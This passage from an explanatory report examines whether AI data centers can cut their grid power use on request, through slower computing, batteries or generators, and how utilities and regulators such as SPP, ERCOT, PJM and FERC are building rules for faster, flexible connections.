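The simulation leaves out most of what makes frontier training hard to slow. Lu and Xu assume that power changes in proportion to speed, and that chips can change speed instantly with no loss from restarting or waiting for one another. They model frontier and batch training with the same physical rules, and frontier training fares better mainly because they set a higher penalty for delaying it. The simulation is useful evidence that a mixed site can protect its most valuable run, but not of how well a real run would tolerate being slowed.

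There appears to be no public measurement of a frontier training run slowing down at a utility's request. Of Emerald's five field tests, the one in Phoenix used the most chips, 256. Google, which trains frontier models, has agreed with several utilities to reduce power use at certain data centers, and Latitude Media describes two of the agreements as covering machine learning work. That work could be smaller training jobs or batch processing, so the agreements are not evidence that Google would slow a frontier run.

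### Does the shift to inference help?

Inference now accounts for most AI computing, according to Latitude Media's *A reality check on flexible data centers* (2026). Peter Hirschboeck, an energy analyst who advises Emerald, told the outlet that software flexibility may become a niche feature of training sites, because inference can't be slowed.

That is too pessimistic about inference. Power caps can save a lot of power with a modest loss of speed, and companies can send requests to another city, as Emerald's test between Virginia and Chicago showed. Sivaram also objects to treating inference as one kind of work, since batch inference can wait. Fine-tuning can wait too, and he expects it to grow as companies adapt open models.

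The shift probably makes more of the load flexible where batch work or fine-tuning replaces frontier training, and less of it flexible where chatbots replace deferrable training. Chatbot use is also often high when grid demand is high. In Lu and Xu's data, inference used 49% of its capacity at those times and 44% when grid demand was low.

The mix of work at a single site matters more to its utility than the industry average. If Lu and Xu's site stopped all its batch jobs, it would save 165 MW, or 15% of the power it uses for computing. To reach 25%, it would need another 110 MW from frontier training, inference or its battery. The mix can also change within a year, since a company may train a large model at a site and then use the same chips to run it. This may make it harder to keep a promise to the utility that depends on having plenty of batch work.

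### Batteries and generators

On-site equipment avoids these problems because the chips keep running. Its cost depends on the longest cut it has to cover, while the cost of slowing the chips depends on how much computing the site loses over the year.

At an illustrative $200 per kilowatt-hour, a battery that supplies one megawatt for two hours costs $400,000. Spread over the 13-year battery life that Newkirk and colleagues assume, that is about $31,000 a year before interest, almost the same as the value of the computing lost at a 0.25% curtailment rate. A battery that supplies one megawatt for 24 hours costs $4.8 million. Shutting down a megawatt of computing for that long loses $36,000, so the larger battery would have to prevent more than 130 such shutdowns to pay for itself.

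This is Sivaram's main argument against relying on batteries alone. Roberts replied that most cuts last two hours or less. But a data center that has promised to stay below a power limit must also handle the longest cut, which lasted 16 hours at the worst site in Brancucci and colleagues' study. Long cuts are also difficult to handle with software, and a day-long cut would break many of the limits on lost speed that customers set in Phoenix.

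Batteries are a better investment if they earn money between cuts. Evolved Energy Research's *What Data Center Flexibility Really Costs*, which models California's grid, finds that storage is expensive if it runs only during rare cuts, but can pay for itself where electricity prices differ enough between peak and off-peak hours. Some developers are already buying batteries to get power sooner. Latitude Media reports that Aligned Data Centers is installing a 31 MW battery in Portland General Electric's territory and expects to open two years early as a result.

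Diesel generators can run through a long cut as long as they have fuel, and many data centers already own them as backup. Evolved Energy Research finds that they are the cheapest way to cover a small number of peak hours, because they cost little to buy even though their power is expensive. If fuel and wear came to $500 per MWh, running a generator would cost a third as much as losing the computing. As more flexible data centers join the same grid, the cuts grow longer and diesel becomes less suitable.

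Generators also pollute, and Sivaram told Latitude Media that air permits often prevent their regular use. Emergencies can be an exception. During a storm in early 2026, the US Department of Energy told data centers in PJM to run their backup generators, according to Reuters' *Stressed US grid forcing data centers to get more flexible* (2026).

Batteries and slower chips produce no exhaust on site, but their effect on emissions depends on which power plants run when the battery recharges or the delayed work resumes. In a model described by MIT Sloan, flexible data centers raised emissions by up to 3% in two regions with more coal and gas power, because shifting demand to save money sometimes led fossil plants to run more. Cuts limited to a few dozen peak hours a year would move much less energy than the shifts in that model, so their effect on emissions should be smaller.

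## Will utilities and regulators give flexible data centers faster connections?

Some are starting to, though most of the rules are new or unfinished. By late 2026, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a grid operator covering parts of 14 central states, had federal approval to connect large users early if they accept cuts to their power. Texas was still finishing similar rules. In October 2026, federal regulators rejected most of the plan from PJM, another grid operator.

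The weakness of this bargain is that once a data center is connected, cutting power only costs it money. The utility has skipped or postponed an upgrade, so at peak times it lacks the capacity to serve the site at full power. Suppose the lines into an area can carry another 300 MW on the hottest afternoon of the year, and the utility connects a 500 MW site that promises to cut its use by 200 MW. If the site stays at full power, the utility has to overload its lines or cut off other customers.

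### How a utility can enforce a cut

The utility first needs a meter that reports the site's power use in real time. A promise to stay below a fixed limit is the easiest to check. If the site instead promises to cut its use by a certain amount, someone has to estimate how much it would otherwise have used.

The contract can also set a financial penalty. The penalty has to exceed the value of the computing the site would lose, and even a large one is charged only after the lines have overloaded. Taking away the site's extra power is a stronger threat, because a megawatt of chips can earn about $13 million a year in rent. But a utility may hesitate to cut off that power to one of its largest customers, and doing so afterward wouldn't help during the emergency.

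Some utilities therefore want to be able to cut a data center's power themselves. Silicon Valley Power serves 58 data centers within 20 square miles of Santa Clara, California. Its chief operating officer, Chris Karwick, told Utility Dive that it is "non-negotiable" that a data center wanting a faster connection and more power give the utility full control of the breaker that feeds it.

Data centers find that hard to accept, according to EPRI's Anuja Ratnayake, because a sudden loss of power puts sensitive, expensive hardware at risk. Opening the breaker can also disturb the grid. If a gigawatt of demand suddenly disappears, power plants briefly produce more than customers use, and the grid's frequency rises until the plants reduce their output. But Ratnayake said utilities have learned from older demand response programs that they can't always depend on voluntary cuts.

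The two sides could agree to use the breaker only as a last resort, after the site has had time to slow its computing or start its generators. SPP's rules for large users already include a remote disconnect and a limit on how fast a site may change its power. Climate Solutions Law gives that limit as 20 MW per minute. At that rate, a 500 MW site needs 10 minutes to cut its power by 40% and 25 minutes to shut down. Emerald's small cluster in London made a 40% cut in a little over a minute, so at large sites the grid's ability to handle sudden changes may matter more than the software's speed.

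Emerald's approach leaves another conflict between utilities and data centers unsettled. Its head of product, Mansi Shah, told Utility Dive that the utility defines the size, notice, frequency and length of the cuts in advance, while the data center sets "hard floors" to protect critical work in all circumstances. If a 500 MW site sets its floor at 300 MW and has no batteries or generators, the utility can count on a cut of only 200 MW and must still build whatever it needs to serve the other 300 MW at the peak.

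EPRI is trying to standardize the flexibility that data centers promise. Its FlexMosaic framework sorts them into five classes, from those that help in rare emergencies to those that steady the grid's frequency. Utilities and data centers still lack a standard binding contract.

### The main rules and their status

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, while states regulate utilities' service to individual customers. A flexible connection can involve both FERC and state regulators. Most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's authority, so its grid operator, ERCOT, answers mainly to the state.

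| Scheme | Who may join | What the site gives up | What it gains | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPP's conditional service | Users of 50 MW or more | Power when the grid is tight | A faster connection | FERC approved it in June 2026 |
| ERCOT's controllable loads | Large sites that can follow ERCOT's instructions | Power when the local price reaches the site's bid | Earlier connection | ERCOT was still finalizing the rules in September |
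| PJM's services for data centers beside power plants | Data centers that share a location with a plant | Some or all of their guaranteed grid power | Power before upgrades finish, or a smaller reservation | FERC ordered them in December 2025 and required further revisions in June |
| PJM's interim service | Large users without enough new generation of their own | Power when supply is tight | Connection before enough new plants exist | FERC rejected it in October |
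| Silicon Valley Power's program | Data centers in its territory | Control of the breaker | Faster connection and more power | The utility has launched it, with a pilot under way |

SPP is the furthest along of the grid operators. In January 2026, FERC approved its special study process for users of at least 50 MW (Wright & Talisman, *The HILLs Have Ayes*, 2026). In June, FERC also approved the conditional service, which SPP calls CHILLS. This non-firm service aims to bring large users online quickly, but SPP may cut their power when the grid is strained (Howland, *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*, 2026). SPP advertises a path to a connection agreement within 90 days, but a site may still need its own substation and lines before it can connect.

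Pacific Gas & Electric's Flex Connect program in California applies the same idea to local equipment. The utility connects a customer before finishing an upgrade and limits the customer's power in the hours when the equipment is at capacity.

### How it would work in Texas

Under ERCOT's plan, a data center becomes a "controllable load resource", which sends ERCOT live data, follows its instructions and pays penalties if it fails to. Under the proposed provisional version, new sites that accept these duties could connect earlier. Arushi Sharma Frank, an energy market expert and senior adviser to Emerald, described the plan in *Dispatchability, Not Vibes* (2025) while helping to write it. ERCOT is also moving toward studying large connection requests in batches instead of one at a time.

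Suppose the operator of a 200 MW data center tells ERCOT that it will buy power at any price below $2,000 per MWh. One evening, a power line into the area reaches its limit. ERCOT's software, which calculates a separate price for each point on the network, first relieves the line in cheaper ways, such as running a nearby gas plant. As these run out, the price at the data center's connection point climbs from $80 to $2,000.

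The software then instructs the data center to reduce its draw to 140 MW. Emerald Conductor or a similar program divides the 60 MW cut between slower computing and batteries or generators. The data center's operator must comply and can't declare the site unavailable while it is drawing power.

If the cut lasts an hour, the site avoids buying 60 MWh, which saves $120,000 if it pays the local wholesale price. If the site makes the whole cut by slowing its chips, it loses about $90,000 of computing at $1,500 per MWh, for a net gain of about $30,000. It still has to buy the other 140 MWh for $280,000, unless it fixed its price in advance.

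Unless the rules limit high bids, a site could also use its bid to gain an early connection and then rarely have to cut its power use. An owner who accepts Royal's estimate that computing is worth $6,350 per MWh on average would want to bid that much, and ERCOT would then use other options, even expensive ones, before cutting the site's power.

Texas also has a harsher rule, Senate Bill 6. This 2025 law covers new users of 75 MW or more and makes data centers among the first to lose power when the grid is close to failing, without giving them an earlier connection in return. Frank argues that data centers will face cuts in an emergency anyway, so they may as well choose the controllable service, plan for the cuts and connect sooner.

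### Why PJM's plan failed

PJM has moved more slowly, partly because it is short of power plants as well as lines. Its board decided that large users should either bring their own capacity or cut their power use when PJM asks, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. Users who didn't bring enough would go onto an interim service and make these cuts when supply was tight. PJM had no authority to force the cuts itself, so it assigned enforcement to others, as Ascend Analytics' *PJM's Big Experiment is About to Begin* explains.

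FERC rejected the interim service on October 9, 2026. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). SPP's service may have been easier to approve because users choose it in exchange for speed, while PJM would have imposed cuts on anyone who didn't bring enough new generation.

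FERC is open to some flexible connections. In its *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), FERC told PJM to create new services for data centers located beside power plants. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes how they work. One is an interim non-firm service that lasts until the necessary grid upgrades are complete. Under another, the data center reserves a fixed amount of grid power, and PJM plans and buys capacity only for that amount. For example, a 500 MW data center beside a 400 MW plant might reserve 100 MW. If the plant fails, the data center has to cut its power use by 400 MW, use its own backup or pay a penalty.

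PJM filed rules for these services in February 2026, and FERC ordered further revisions in June, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). Also in June, FERC told all six regional grid operators it oversees to accommodate flexible users. The operators must offer interim non-firm service while upgrades are under way, according to the law firm White & Case.

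That helps a data center waiting for power lines, but it doesn't settle what happens when there aren't enough power plants, the problem PJM's rejected service tried to address. The grid operators filed their responses on November 16, and these are still proposals. PJM would study new users and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while other operators focused on flexibility and on users bringing their own capacity, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

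### Is flexible load a "regulatory fiction"?

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, is the best-known critic of flexible data centers. It called them a "regulatory fiction" in a November 2025 report, according to Latitude Media's *Is data center flexibility a regulatory fiction*.

The monitor had argued a month earlier, in Monitoring Analytics' *PJM CIFP Proposal* (2025), that cutting demand isn't equivalent to building a power plant. For the two to be equivalent, a data center would have to stop whenever other customers needed the capacity, not only in emergencies or for the limited hours its backup generators may run. PJM forecast about 30 GW of new data center demand, so the monitor warned that such interruptions could be frequent. ICF estimated that a similar amount of flexible load would be interrupted for about 80 hours a year on average and over 300 in extreme conditions,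 which suggests this is a fair concern in bad years.

The monitor's other main objection was that PJM had neither the authority nor the ability to order or enforce the cuts. It made this argument to FERC in Monitoring Analytics' *Complaint of the Independent Market Monitor for PJM* (2025), and asked FERC to confirm that PJM could make new data centers wait until there was enough capacity. FERC denied the complaint.

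The monitor also estimated that if PJM added 20 GW of data centers and all of them were flexible, other customers would pay an extra $396 million a year, Latitude Media reports. If 10% opted out, they would pay an extra $5.48 billion. PJM's region has about 67 million people, so the cost per resident would rise from about $6 to $82. A shortfall of only 2 GW can add this much because it raises the price of capacity across the whole market. The estimate assumes that the shortfall triggers scarcity prices, which is plausible now that PJM's auctions have failed to secure enough capacity.

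Frank largely agrees with the monitor about PJM's existing programs. They often combine many small customers across a wide area, and PJM may not know where each one connects to the network. It can't order a particular data center to cut its power use to relieve a particular line. Frank proposes adopting something like the Texas system, in which each site has its own duty to cut and faces penalties if it doesn't.

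In its annual report, the monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), still prefers that data centers bring new generation, but it now says those that don't could connect if PJM can curtail them fully, before existing demand response customers. The data centers would not be paid for curtailment, and the rule would have to apply to each one individually. Frank wants something similar, since the main reward in Texas would also be a faster connection rather than payments. The monitor's objection therefore applies strongly to voluntary programs, but much less to a limit that the grid operator or utility can enforce.

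PJM came close to needing such a limit in May 2026. Sightline Climate, a market research firm, reports that 40.4 GW of PJM's power plants were offline for maintenance when unusually hot weather pushed the demand forecast above 135 GW. PJM expected to have only 5.8 GW in reserve. It asked the Department of Energy for permission to disconnect data centers so that they would switch to backup generators, but the department allowed it only to ask them to switch voluntarily. Demand was 2 GW below the forecast, and the data centers stayed connected.

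Demand that day was well below PJM's summer record of the year before, so the Duke method, which uses only past peaks, would have missed much of the danger. A contract that allows cuts only in midsummer or midwinter would have missed it too.

### What happens to other customers' bills?

Data centers have already raised costs in PJM. PJM's market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of charges in the last four capacity auctions, or 46% of the total, to existing and expected data centers, according to Utility Dive. In the first seven months of 2026, these charges added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale price of electricity, Utility Dive reports. If a utility passed on the full amount, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 more.

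Consumer advocates mostly side with the monitor. The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate (2026) supported the monitor's complaint, arguing that existing customers were paying unfair prices for less reliable service. The Joint Consumer Advocates objected to charging utilities for data centers they don't serve. In a September 2026 poll reported by Harder, 84% of Americans were concerned about data centers' effect on local electricity prices, and more than three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans wanted developers to pay for the grid upgrades their data centers need.

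Supporters of flexibility reply that it can lower bills. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, so selling more power through the same lines spreads that cost over more sales. Sivaram (2026), in *Data centers can be good citizens*, cites an estimate by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, that rates fall by about 3.4% for each 10% increase in grid use. A 2026 study from Duke's Nicholas Institute found that cutting data centers' peak demand by 1% to 2% could lower rates by 0.5% to 2.8%, according to Utility Dive.

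These savings depend on data centers reliably cutting their power use when required. PJM buys generating capacity to cover expected peak demand plus a reserve. A flexible data center avoids the cost of that capacity only if PJM leaves the flexible part of its demand out of the forecast, which is unsafe if the site might not cut. Regulators also have to make the data center pay its share of grid costs. FERC's June orders require large users to guarantee a minimum contribution to transmission costs, backed by strict credit terms.

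### Has any large AI site connected sooner?

Google has gone further than most companies in signing contracts. Tyler Norris, who led the Duke headroom study and now works on energy markets at Google, told Harder that the company has committed to cut its demand by up to 1 GW in total through agreements with utilities across the country.

Outsiders can't judge how much these deals help the grid. *How data centers can learn to turn off and help the grid* (Plautz, 2025) found that public filings for two of them, with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, did not show the size and length of the cuts, the start date or the payment. An Indiana consumer group planned to challenge that secrecy. Indiana Michigan Power said its deal would help it avoid investing in new generation. The Tennessee Valley Authority said it would still need more generation because technology companies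 had requested over 11 GW.

Emerald, Google and NVIDIA launched the AI Energy Management Alliance in September 2026 by reviving a largely inactive group founded in 2014 to represent demand response companies. Its roughly 20 members include Anthropic, the utilities National Grid and AES, and the power producers Constellation, NRG and RWE. The alliance wants regulators to offer faster and larger connections to any data center that can cut its draw from the grid, whether it uses software, batteries or generators. Sivaram told Harder that a site should qualify only if its cuts are "verifiable and enforceable", which is also the monitor's main demand.

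Until recently, developers had little reason to accept such terms. Sightline Climate says they could often find a utility willing to offer firm service, and that promising to be flexible did little to shorten the wait. That is changing as firm connections become scarce. James Kacergis of Terawulf, which is building a 750 MW AI data center, told Utility Dive that a company wanting grid power at scale can no longer get it every hour of the year.

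The best evidence of earlier connections comes from Oregon. In May 2026, Sightline Climate reported that Portland General Electric was connecting 80 MW of flexible data centers that year, with another 320 MW to follow. The utility is working with GridCARE, which uses software to look for places where a small amount of flexibility would free up capacity. Aligned also expects to open its data center in the utility's territory two years early.

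There appears to be no public record of a large AI site that started running sooner because it agreed to slow its computing. Aligned's early opening depends on its battery, and Sightline Climate doesn't say whether the 80 MW will flex through software, batteries or generators.
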